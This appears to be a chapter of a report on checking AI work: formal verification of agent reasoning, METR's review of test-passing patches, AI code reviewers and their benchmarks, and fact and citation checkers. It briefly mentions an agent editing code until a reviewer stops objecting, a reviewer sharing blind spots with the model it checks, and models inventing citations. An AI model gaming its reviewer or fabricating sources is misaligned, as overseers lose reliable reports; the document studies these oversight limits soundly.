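A proof covers every input, but it shows only that the code follows the stated rule. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs and Test Oracles* (2026), language models wrote the rules for programs in Dafny, the language that Maji used. Some programs passed the proof even though the rule was wrong or too weak, and tests with known answers exposed the mistake.

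Formal tools can also check an agent's reasoning about code. Suppose a program uses a variable before giving it a value, and an agent explains in prose how this happened. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, had a model translate such explanations into short formal statements, for example that a variable has no value at line 375 and that its contents reach line 2538. A logic program then checked whether the statements were enough to establish the agent's conclusion. For the explanation to be right, two things must hold:

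1. The code supports the agent's claims.
2. The claims imply the conclusion.

The tool checks only whether the claims imply the conclusion. An agent that misread the code could therefore still get a "yes" if its false claims implied its conclusion.

That didn't happen in the main experiment, which covered 20 real bugs with five explanations each. People judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The tool answered "yes" to 18 of these and "don't know" to the other 70, and it never answered "yes" to an invalid one. Most of the "don't know" answers came from the model leaving out some of the agent's claims in translation. When Sistla and colleagues repeated the translation five times and combined the results, the tool confirmed 36. A team could accept those 36 explanations but would still have to read the other 64.

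In the second experiment, the agent judged whether two versions of a piece of code do the same thing. It was wrong about 8 of the 20 pairs, and the tool caught 6 of the errors. In one pair, a loop in one version read a character from memory before checking that its position was inside the text, while the other version checked first. The agent called them equivalent, but the version that reads first can access memory it shouldn't.

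The tool also rejected three of the agent's correct answers, so a third of its nine disagreements with the agent were false alarms. In one, a programmer had replaced a "switch" statement with an equivalent series of "if" statements, and the tool's vocabulary was too limited to show that they matched. For the two errors the tool missed, both it and the agent classified equivalent versions as different. The agent hadn't retrieved all the relevant code, and the tool had no other information.

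Altogether, the tool declared 3 pairs equivalent and was right each time. It declared 17 pairs different and was wrong on 5 of them. An engineer checking whether a rewrite is safe could rely on the tool's approval more than on its objections, though 3 approvals is a very small sample.

### Passing the tests and being worth merging

Many requirements never appear in a specification or a test. A request may say that a program should be secure and fast without saying how secure or how fast, and some conflicts between security and speed appear only when someone writes the code. Critics of automated checking argue that matching real software to its specification will therefore always require judgement. Letting an agent repeat its work until the tests pass doesn't solve this, because it removes only the faults that the tests can detect.

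The research organisation METR has the most direct evidence on how much tests miss. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have accepted only 68 percent of the human-written ones.

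METR divided each model's merge rate by that figure. If the maintainers would merge 34 percent of a model's patches, the adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They rejected some patches only for style or the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

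The gap may be smaller in practice. The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made approval easier.

The critics are right that passing tests isn't enough, though judging by the 68 percent, maintainers' judgement seems to vary too. But people need judgement most when deciding what the program should do and which results would show that it does it. Once the maintainer has chosen Gregorian dates, running the function is enough to show whether it returns 5 May for 2480.

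Failing the tests was also a good reason to reject a patch. METR had the maintainers review 31 patches that failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This can be consistent with OpenAI's 59.4 percent, which is the share of problems with faulty tests among those a strong model often failed. A patch that fails a faulty test can still be wrong for other reasons. METR's sample is also small enough that the true rate could be several times higher than one in 27.

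A project can turn some of its maintainers' objections into automatic checks. If maintainers keep rejecting patches that ignore a naming convention, a linter can enforce it before they review the next patch. For an objection such as "this is hard to follow", someone still has to read the code.

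## How well do AI reviewers find faults in code changes?

Most projects have someone read each pull request before merging it. An AI reviewer is a model-based verifier that does this job. In a large 2026 benchmark, the best AI reviewer found 72 percent of the known bugs in open-source pull requests, counting only its first five comments. AI reviewers did worse on one company's private code, and the benchmark didn't measure how many of their other comments were wrong.

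### From a diff to a comment

Suppose an AI reviewer receives the pull request for Orthodox Easter, and the function has the fault of always adding 13 days to the Julian date. A thorough review would go like this:

1. **Read the change.** The reviewer opens the diff and the pull request's title and description.
2. **Search the repository.** It looks for the code that calls the function and finds that users can pick any year up to 2500.
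3. **Form a suspicion.** The gap between the two calendars grows over the centuries, so a fixed 13 days may be wrong for later years.
4. **Test it.** The reviewer runs the function for 2480, gets 2 May, and compares that with a published table, which gives 5 May.
5. **Report or drop it.** It posts a comment on the faulty line with both dates as evidence. If the calendar had stopped at 2099, it would have dropped the suspicion.

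AI reviewers do little testing. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, recorded what ten models did as they reviewed pull requests. The models spent 75 percent of their turns reading and searching, and only 8 percent running code. Claude Opus 5, which found the most bugs, ran code in 9.7 percent of its turns, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9 percent. Opus 5's reviews were also longer, with a median of about 35 turns compared with 17 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

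Running code helped Opus 5 find a few bugs that other models missed. In one review, it installed the project's development kit and built a small test project to prove that a file was missing from the finished program.

When the reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. They opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of reviews and commented on it in 80.2 percent, but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. Sometimes the author's comments and description misled them. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. A reviewer needs the description to learn what the author intended, but has to check separately that the code does it.

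### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early AI reviewer from OpenAI. CriticGPT read a question and ChatGPT's answer, then wrote a critique with comments attached to quoted lines. It had no repository to search and could not run the code.

To train CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors checked that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about at least one real bug in each piece of code, they could tell whether a critique had found it. OpenAI trained the model to write critiques that would rank highly.

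Raters compared CriticGPT's critiques with those written by other contractors. They preferred CriticGPT's in 63 percent of cases when the errors were ChatGPT's own, and in more than 80 percent when people had inserted the bugs. CriticGPT also caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT had an advantage on inserted bugs because most of its training examples contained them.

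CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques contained more of them. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted a comment and less often added one.

### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

OpenAI later trained a dedicated reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use. The new reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. OpenAI reported the following results about its own product.

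When GPT-5 could read only the diff, it made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could also read the repository and run code, and special training for review improved it further. Instructions alone usually can't improve both precision and recall. Telling the reviewer to report only what will certainly break raises precision but lowers recall, and asking for as many findings as possible does the opposite. Extra evidence can improve both because the reviewer can use it to confirm a real fault or drop a mistaken suspicion before writing its comments.

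The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46 percent led to a change in the code, compared with 53 percent of its comments on pull requests by people. OpenAI concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both.

However, the same underlying model, trained differently for each task, both wrote and reviewed the Codex pull requests. If it overlooks a fault in both roles, it makes no review comment, so the fault does not affect the 46 percent figure. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly measure whether the model misses or avoids its own errors, and that the two groups of pull requests may differ in other ways.

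A second experiment gives more reason for concern. The team varied how much computation the reviewer could use and counted how many known faults it found in OpenAI's own code. The reviewer found a large share of the serious faults even with little computation. But it consistently found fewer faults in Codex's code than in people's code, and its performance fell faster on Codex's code as it had less computation to use. The reviewer and Codex may share weaknesses, or Codex's errors may simply be harder to see. An earlier review model had flagged the known faults and people had confirmed them, so the test leaves out any faults that model missed.

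### When a finding is worth reporting

Trębacz and colleagues also give a formula for the value of a finding:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a real bug before the merge saves 120 minutes, that checking a finding takes 10, and that a false alarm costs another 15, perhaps because the author starts on an unnecessary repair. If p is the chance that the finding is correct:

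value = 120p − 10 − 15(1 − p) = 135p − 25

The value is positive when p is more than 25 / 135, or about 19 percent, so a reviewer can be wrong most of the time and still save work. In the earlier example of the better agent, only 27 percent of the verifier's failing verdicts were right. With these times, each failing verdict would still save about 11 minutes on average.

A reviewer needs much better evidence to report a minor fault. If catching a real one would save only 30 minutes, such findings have to be right more than 56 percent of the time to be worth reporting. If it would save less than 10 minutes, even a finding that is certain to be correct isn't worth reporting, because checking it takes more time than it saves. This is why OpenAI counts some accurate comments on style as harmful.

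The formula treats each finding separately, but a developer who has checked five false alarms in a row may not read the sixth comment, which could be about a real bug. OpenAI accepted lower recall to avoid this. The formula also assigns a value of zero when the reviewer reports nothing, whether the code is sound or broken, so it helps a team decide which findings to show but doesn't measure how well the reviewer finds faults.

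OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it uses automated checks to train models to write code. No developer has to read the false alarms during training, so the checks can be oversensitive in order to catch more errors.

### A team of reviewers

Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation says that the company's reviewer uses several agents, each looking for a different class of fault. A further step checks the possible faults against the code's actual behaviour to remove false alarms. The system then merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them on the relevant lines, labelling each as important, minor, or a bug that predates the change. By default, it does not block merges. A team can require stronger evidence, for example by having every claim about the code's behaviour cite a specific line instead of inferring it from a name.

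*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's March 2026 announcement of the product, reports the company's own figures. An average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. The reviewer found something in 84 percent of changes over 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 findings, and in 31 percent of changes under 50 lines. It also flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem.

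Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. The actual share of incorrect findings could be higher, because engineers can ignore a wrong finding without marking it. The announcement doesn't include the share of findings that engineers rated or any figure for missed bugs.

### A reviewer from another company

On 30 March 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that runs Codex inside Claude Code, a competitor's product (*codex-plugin-cc*, 2026). It offers an ordinary review and an "adversarial" one, which looks for weaknesses and challenges the design (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches a Codex plugin that runs inside Anthropic's Claude Code*). Users can also turn on a gate, still experimental in April, that stops Claude Code from finalising changes until Codex has reviewed them. The security company Trail of Bits offers a similar tool, *Second Opinion*,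 which reports another model's findings but leaves the fixes to the user.

The adversarial review could find design problems that an ordinary review accepts. It could also raise more false alarms, which matter more when the gate is on because they could delay sound work.

Yang and colleagues tested whether reviews from different companies' models work better together. They had GPT-5.6 Sol merge three reviews into one list and counted the known bugs in the list's first five findings. The table shows the average over 1,000 open-source pull requests.

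| Set-up | Known bugs found | Cost per pull request |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5.6 Sol review | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| Three GPT-5.6 Sol reviews, merged | 60.8% | $6.31 |
| Reviews by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, merged | 59.8% | $6.24 |
| One GPT-5.6 Sol review, with a prompt asking for more comprehensive findings | 62.7% | $1.59 |

Combining models from different companies worked no better than running the same model repeatedly, and a better prompt helped more than either at about a quarter of the cost. The prompt made almost no difference to the stronger Claude Opus 5, though, which already reported more findings. The pull requests came from many authors, most of them presumably people, so the comparison doesn't test whether a different model is better at catching errors that the agent's own model would share.

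### OpenHands' review bot

OpenHands, which makes a coding agent, measured its review bot by which of the bot's suggestions ended up in the merged code. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes six months of use on one of the company's own repositories, with more than 1,000 reviews across over 900 pull requests. The bot reads the change, and a separate agent installs the software and uses it as a customer would. If that agent can't get something to run after several different attempts, it reports it as unverified.

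A language model extracted every suggestion from each pull request and noted whether it came from the bot or a person and whether the merged code reflected it. Wang and Smith then calculated:

precision = bot suggestions adopted / all bot suggestions

recall = bot suggestions adopted / all suggestions adopted

The bot's reported precision was approaching that of human reviewers. But pull requests with no suggestions were counted as having perfect precision, so a bot that never commented would score 100 percent.

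Their recall also differs from the catch rate because it leaves out faults that nobody noticed. Suppose a pull request has ten faults. If the bot finds three, a person finds one more, and the author fixes all four, the bot's recall by this definition is 75 percent, while its catch rate is 30 percent.

Wang and Smith also found that the average time to merge a pull request fell by 58 percent after the bot was introduced, but without a comparison group, they can't show that the bot caused the drop. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many of the AI comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

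### Tests with known bugs

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses the issues that human reviewers raised on past pull requests as its list of known faults. Four tools, including Claude Code and Codex, found about 40 percent of them. But human reviewers miss bugs and sometimes raise trivial points, so an AI reviewer can get a lower score for finding different faults that are just as real.

Two other benchmarks use bugs that developers later fixed. For each bug, the project's history shows which pull request last changed the faulty lines before the fix. The researchers give that pull request to an AI reviewer and see whether it finds the bug.

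In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, first with a single look at the diff and then with a loop in which the model criticised and revised its own review. Every model caught more bugs with the loop, though the gain was not always significant. The best systems still found only about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1 percent.

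Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from 500 bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 500 that people had discovered afterwards. The AI reviewers could explore the repository and run code, and nobody told them that there was a bug to find. The team checked a random sample of 40 bugs and judged 37 to be real and detectable.

| Benchmark | Known faults | Reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
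| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Issues that human reviewers raised | Four review tools | About 40% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Bugs that developers fixed after the merge | GPT-5-mini, revising its review | 33.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs that people found after the merge | GPT-5-mini | 33.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs that people found after the merge | Claude Opus 5 | 64.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs that human reviewers caught before the merge | Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% |

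GPT-5-mini scored almost the same in both benchmarks on bugs that had escaped human review, despite the different set-ups. This suggests that the difference between "a third" and "72 percent" comes mostly from the models, and from the bugs caught before the merge, which are easier to find. Models have improved quickly in the benchmark with the 72 percent result, where Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7 percent of all the bugs and Opus 5 found 71.9 percent five months later.

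Some of those results could come from memory, since a model may have seen the public fixes in training. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, also tested four strong models on 800 pull requests from two private repositories, which can't have been in the training data. The models performed up to 25.5 percent worse on these. About a fifth of the gap arises because fewer of the private bugs were visible in the diff itself (23 percent, compared with 46 percent in the open-source projects). The rest may come from the models' lack of project knowledge, their memory of the public code, or something else.

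On the open-source projects, the odds of detecting a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it required knowledge from elsewhere. Bugs were harder to find in large changes and in changes meant to fix another bug. The reviewers were better at finding serious bugs than minor ones, as were the two strongest models that Pereira and colleagues tested. GPT-5.2 found 46 percent of the high-severity bugs and 27 percent of the medium-severity ones.

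These catch rates don't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six findings per pull request, and Yang and colleagues checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. The rest could be real faults, matters of taste or mistakes. Pereira and colleagues had three models judge whether each comment was useful, but the models gave quite different scores. Three expert developers also labelled a sample of the comments, and pairs of them agreed on only 48 to 75 percent.

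### People and AI reviewers together

If human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 combined their findings, Yang and colleagues calculate, they would catch 82.1 percent of the known bugs. People had caught half of the bugs by design, and Opus 5 found 64.2 percent of the rest:

combined catch rate = 50% + 50% × 64.2% = 82.1%

This assumes that people would still find all the same bugs after seeing the AI's comments, which may not be true. In a controlled experiment that the paper cites, AI reviews drew expert developers' attention to other parts of the code. The developers found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. The 82.1 percent also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

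People tended to be better at catching code that would be hard to maintain, and models at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. A maintainer with an hour to review the Easter change might therefore let an AI reviewer look for crashes and wrong dates, and spend more of the hour deciding whether the function belongs in the program in that form.

### What developers do with the comments

The largest field study here, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), covers 54,713 comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex made on pull requests in 341 open-source Python projects. The study counts a comment as resolved if someone marked its discussion as resolved on GitHub. By this measure, developers resolved 72.9 percent of Copilot's comments, 67.2 percent of Cursor's and 54.8 percent of Codex's.

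The three tools comment on different things, so the ranking doesn't show that Copilot is the best reviewer. Of the resolved comments, 18 percent of Copilot's and 89 percent of Codex's were about functional defects. Many of Copilot's others suggested a different approach or better documentation. An author can accept a new sentence in the documentation without much thought, but needs longer to check a claim that the program is broken.

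Most unresolved comments got no reply, so nobody knows why they stayed unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the 1,056 that did get a reply. In 114 of these, the developer had accepted the comment but hadn't marked it as resolved. In 112, the developer explained that the code was written that way on purpose, which the reviewer often had no way to detect. Only 67 of the comments were wrong, including one that flagged the grammar of a message that was already correct.

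Acceptance rates vary a lot between settings, and they depend partly on how easy a comment is to act on. Cynthia and colleagues cite earlier research in which 60 to 70 percent of AI comments stayed unresolved. In their own data, the best predictor of resolution was whether the comment included a code change the author could apply directly, and long comments were resolved less often. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), a study of 16 review tools on GitHub, had found much the same.

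### An accepted comment can be wrong

Authors can also accept mistaken comments. Suppose an AI reviewer reports a real date-library function as invented, as in the earlier example, and the programmer replaces the function in the Easter code with a longer formula. The comment led to a change and someone marked it as resolved, so it counts as a success in every acceptance figure, even though the original code was right. An agent that edits its code until the reviewer stops objecting could accept many such comments a day.

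Authors ignore correct comments too, because the fault is minor, the release is due, or they plan to fix it later. The two errors can hide each other. Imagine two reviewers that each make 100 comments:

| | Correct comments | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Acceptance rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80 | 50 | 5 | 55% | 80% |
| Reviewer B | 40 | 35 | 20 | 55% | 40% |

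Both have an acceptance rate close to the 53 percent that OpenAI reported for comments on people's code, but A's comments are correct twice as often.

Acceptance figures don't count the faults that a reviewer missed. In the test by Pereira and colleagues, the judges rated 78 percent of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, but the tool missed more than 90 percent of the known bugs. A team that looked only at its comments would think it was a good reviewer, and might treat a pull request without comments as safe.

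A team can measure what its own AI reviewer misses, as these benchmarks do. Whenever the team fixes a bug, it can trace the faulty lines to the pull request that introduced them and check whether the reviewer flagged the problem. If the team also samples the reviewer's comments to measure precision, it should include comments that the code's authors ignored.

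## How are the facts and citations in AI-written text checked?

A verifier that can't run a text can take it apart and compare each piece with a source. For a page like the helmet report, it would:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Decide which claims need support.
3. Open the source cited for each claim.
4. Compare the claim with the relevant passage.
5. Search independently if the claim has no source, or if the source doesn't settle it.
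6. Return "supported", "contradicted" or "not found".

### FActScore and SAFE

Much of today's claim-by-claim checking of AI text goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three AI systems for short biographies of 183 people. Human annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and looked for them in Wikipedia. A text's score is the share that Wikipedia supports:

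FActScore = supported facts / all facts in the text

ChatGPT scored 58 percent, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71 percent. Judging whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

The score rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies come close to meeting them, but the helmet report doesn't. Its 30 percent figure matters far more than the year of the law, and studies of helmet laws can disagree. The score also doesn't penalize omissions, so a report that left out every study finding no effect could still get 100 percent.

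Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. Their best programs came within 2 percentage points of the human score for each system. But a program can get the overall score right while misjudging individual facts, for example by wrongly passing ten and wrongly failing ten others. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller model did, yet its overall scores were further off for two of the three systems because most of its mistakes were passing unsupported facts, so they did not cancel out. An editor who has to correct particular sentences needs the program that judges individual facts better.

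SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checks claims against web search results instead of Wikipedia. Metropolitansky and Larson describe how it works in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025). A language model splits the text into claims and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. It then writes five Google queries per claim, refining them as results come in, and judges the claim on the top three results for each query.

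### What goes wrong at each step

Splitting can remove a qualifier. Suppose the helmet report had a heading, "Children under 15", above the sentence saying that head injuries fell by 30 percent. A program that copied only the sentence would lose the age group, and the verifier would reject a correct claim.

Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often lost context matters, using 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They compared four programs that split answers into claims, including SAFE's and their own, Claimify. When a model restored the missing context to each claim, the verdict changed for 11.5 to 13.5 percent of claims, depending on the program and the search engine. For another 7 to 10 percent, the verdict stayed "supported" but the evidence was for something else. For example, a sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies could shrink to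 "Miller has been described as an architect", which a page about a building designer named Miller would support.

A claim can also include too much context. *Molecular Facts* (2024) warns that an error in a side detail can make a verifier reject the whole claim. If the claim reads "The law, which the mayor signed in May, covers all ages" but the mayor signed it in June, an editor who sees only the verdict "contradicted" can't tell which part to fix.

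A verifier needs a rule for deciding which claims need support. The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) calls for a citation wherever a sentence introduces a concrete fact, such as a number, a comparison or an attribution. It exempts transitions and summaries of claims that already have citations. Programs without a clear rule check too much. Human annotators judged that 63 percent of the sentences in the Copilot answers contained a factual claim, but SAFE's splitter also extracted claims from nearly all the others. VeriScore, which is more selective, missed 44 percent of the checkable information, and Claimify missed 12 percent. These figures come from Claimify's own developers.

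The cited page may be offline, behind a paywall, or too long for the verifier to read in full. One relevance test described below used only the first 5,000 characters of each source, roughly 800 words. In a long study, a sentence saying that a result applies only to children could easily come after that point.

If the standard for support is loose, weakly supported statements pass the check. *DEEPRUBRIC*'s prompt for judging citations accepts a passage if it supports "some key points" of the statement, so the helmet sentence would pass. A stricter prompt would require the passage to support the number, the group, the period and the strength of the claim.

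Searches can also miss evidence that exists. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that annotators had labelled unsupported and found that 3 of the labels were wrong. In one case, the annotator had read the Wikipedia page on Zamfir Arbore and found nothing about his work for the newspaper *Românul*, but the newspaper's own page mentioned it.

Verifiers also differ in how they treat a claim when they find no evidence for or against it. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), fact-checkers mark a claim false only if there is clear evidence against it, and otherwise mark it true. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) fails a claim if the cited source contradicts it, doesn't mention it, or leaves it uncertain. The first tests whether a claim is true and the second whether its citation supports it, so the same sentence could pass one and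 fail the other. A verifier should therefore report which of the two it checked.

### Four claims from the helmet report

The table applies the procedure to four sentences that the helmet report might contain.

| Claim | What the verifier finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The law covers cyclists of all ages (cites the law) | The law says so | Supported |
| Head injuries fell by 30 percent after the law (cites a study) | The study gives that figure for children only | Not found for cyclists in general |
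| A later review of eleven countries reached the same result (cites a journal article) | The journal published no such article | Not found, and the source appears to be invented |
| New Zealand has required cyclists to wear helmets since 1994 (no citation) | A government page confirms it | Supported, but the citation is missing |

The agent has no reason to contest the first verdict. It could contest the second if the surrounding text already limited the claim to children, because the verifier would have checked the claim without that context. Otherwise, it should add "among children" to the claim. If the study also reported a 12 percent fall for all cyclists, the verdict would be "contradicted", and the agent would have even less reason to contest it.

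To show that the missing article exists, the agent would have to produce a copy or a working identifier. A real article can be absent from the one index the verifier searched, but the agent's recollection isn't evidence that the article exists. Even if the agent invented the article, another review may have reached the result attributed to it, so the verifier should say that the source doesn't exist, not that the claim is false.

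The agent's strongest objection is about the New Zealand sentence, which is true even though a verifier that reads only cited sources would return "not found" for it. The agent could fairly object to any suggestion that the sentence is wrong, but it would still have to add a source because the official asked for one for every factual claim.

### How often citations support the claims

Deep-research agents search the web many times and write long reports with citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), an early benchmark, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent averaged 111 usable citations per report, more than any other system. It also found that the agent's citations were notably less accurate than those of Perplexity's agent.

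Onweller and colleagues tested 14 newer models on 130 research questions. A program paired each sentence with its citation and opened the link. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent of the pages were relevant. The pages supported the facts much less often, from 39 percent of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Even at 77 percent, about two of the helmet report's nine citations would not support the facts they were cited for.

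Some of these failures are probably false alarms, because the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the writer hadn't meant it to cover. The team calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but didn't report its error rate.

In a second experiment, the team limited the number of tool calls, mainly for searching and reading, that two models could make. The table gives the percentage of claims that the cited page supported.

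| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The shares of working links and relevant sources both stayed above 92 percent throughout. Onweller and colleagues think models confuse facts from different sources when they have too many sources to combine. Reports based on more searching may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Either way, a long list of relevant sources is weak evidence that the text represents them correctly.

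AI systems sometimes cite web pages that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses from ten systems, most of them from 2025 or earlier. The abstract gives a total of 53,090 addresses, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The paper classed an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, 3 to 13 percent were invented, and Gemini's deep-research agent had the highest rate. Some of these may have been real pages that the archive never saved, because it is incomplete.

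Knowing whether a failed link points to a dead page or an invented one helps in repairing it. For four OpenAI models, the archive had no record of any of the failed addresses, which suggests that the models had made them up. About two thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's deep-research agent pointed to real pages that had since disappeared, and those links could be replaced with archived copies.

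### How well checkers agree with people

Wilde and colleagues compared AI checkers with human experts on AI-written answers about politics and current events. In one test, the experts and a checker built on GPT-5.2 sorted about 150 cited sources into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The checker's F1 score against the final labels, averaged over the six types, was 0.75.

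They also had to say whether each source was a state-controlled news outlet. The experts agreed less on this (0.69), but the checker's average F1 against the final labels was 0.95. Both questions are about the kind of source, not whether it supports a claim.

Clearer instructions seem to have helped the experts agree. On an earlier set of about 230 sources, their agreement on the type of source rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the team refined the guidelines.

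Knowing a subject isn't enough to make someone a reliable fact-checker. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. The team hid test claims among the real ones, and four out of five test claims contained a deliberate error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier. The specialists judged only 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly. They must therefore have misjudged at least 24 percent of the altered claims, even if they also misjudged every correct one.

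The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9 percent over four rounds in which AI agents challenged existing labels with evidence and the specialists decided whether the agent or the label was right. Judging the evidence for both sides is a different task from finding it, and the difference matters when settling disagreements.

Huang and colleagues also built a checker that reads whole documents instead of search snippets. It judges each sentence in the context of the full report and fails the sentence if any part of it fails. This avoids the errors that come from splitting sentences up, but the writer learns less about what to fix. The checker's accuracy was 27.5 points higher than SAFE's on the team's own benchmark. The team's agents had helped revise the benchmark's labels, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

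Automatic checkers do far better when they know what to look for. For *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), researchers wrote sets of misleading documents, with each set built around one false conclusion. A model then judged whether an agent's final report had adopted that conclusion, and it agreed with the human labels on 99.7 percent of 300 reports. An editor checking the helmet report doesn't know in advance which error it contains.

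### Systems with a separate checking step

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and sends several other agents to search in parallel. When the lead agent has enough material, the system passes the report and the source documents to a separate "CitationAgent", which finds where citations belong and attaches them.

The CitationAgent has its own task and works from the documents. But a citation step that starts with finished sentences and looks for sources to support them could attach the helmet study to the 30 percent claim because that study is the closest match. Anthropic doesn't say whether the CitationAgent can reject or rewrite a claim, or how often its citations are right.

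When Anthropic tests the system, a model grades each report on accuracy, citations, completeness and source quality. Anthropic tried several specialised judges but found that a single prompt returning scores and a pass or fail was the most consistent and matched human judgments best. Human testers still noticed that early agents tended to choose websites designed to rank highly in search results over more authoritative academic papers, a bias the automatic tests had missed.

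Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (March 2026) announced Critique, a feature of the research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that uses a second model to review a draft before the reader sees it. According to Microsoft's help page, GPT writes the report and Claude reviews it. The review checks whether the sources are reliable, whether the report answers the request, and whether every key claim has a precise citation.

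The reviewer then returns an improved report along with its findings. This saves the user a round of corrections, but the same model both finds a fault and decides how to fix it. If Claude wrongly "corrects" a true sentence, GPT can't flag the error unless the system sends the report back to it.

Microsoft tested Critique on 100 research tasks, running each five times, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Compared with the single-model version, factual accuracy rose by 2.58 points, presentation by 3.04, and breadth and depth by 3.33. All three gains were statistically significant. The comparison can't show that using another company's model helped, because Critique also adds a second pass. The judge also came from the same company as the model that wrote the drafts, though that applied to both versions.

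### Invented references in published papers

Papers with invented references have passed peer review. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cited works that don't exist. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 such papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of them came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of these conferences.

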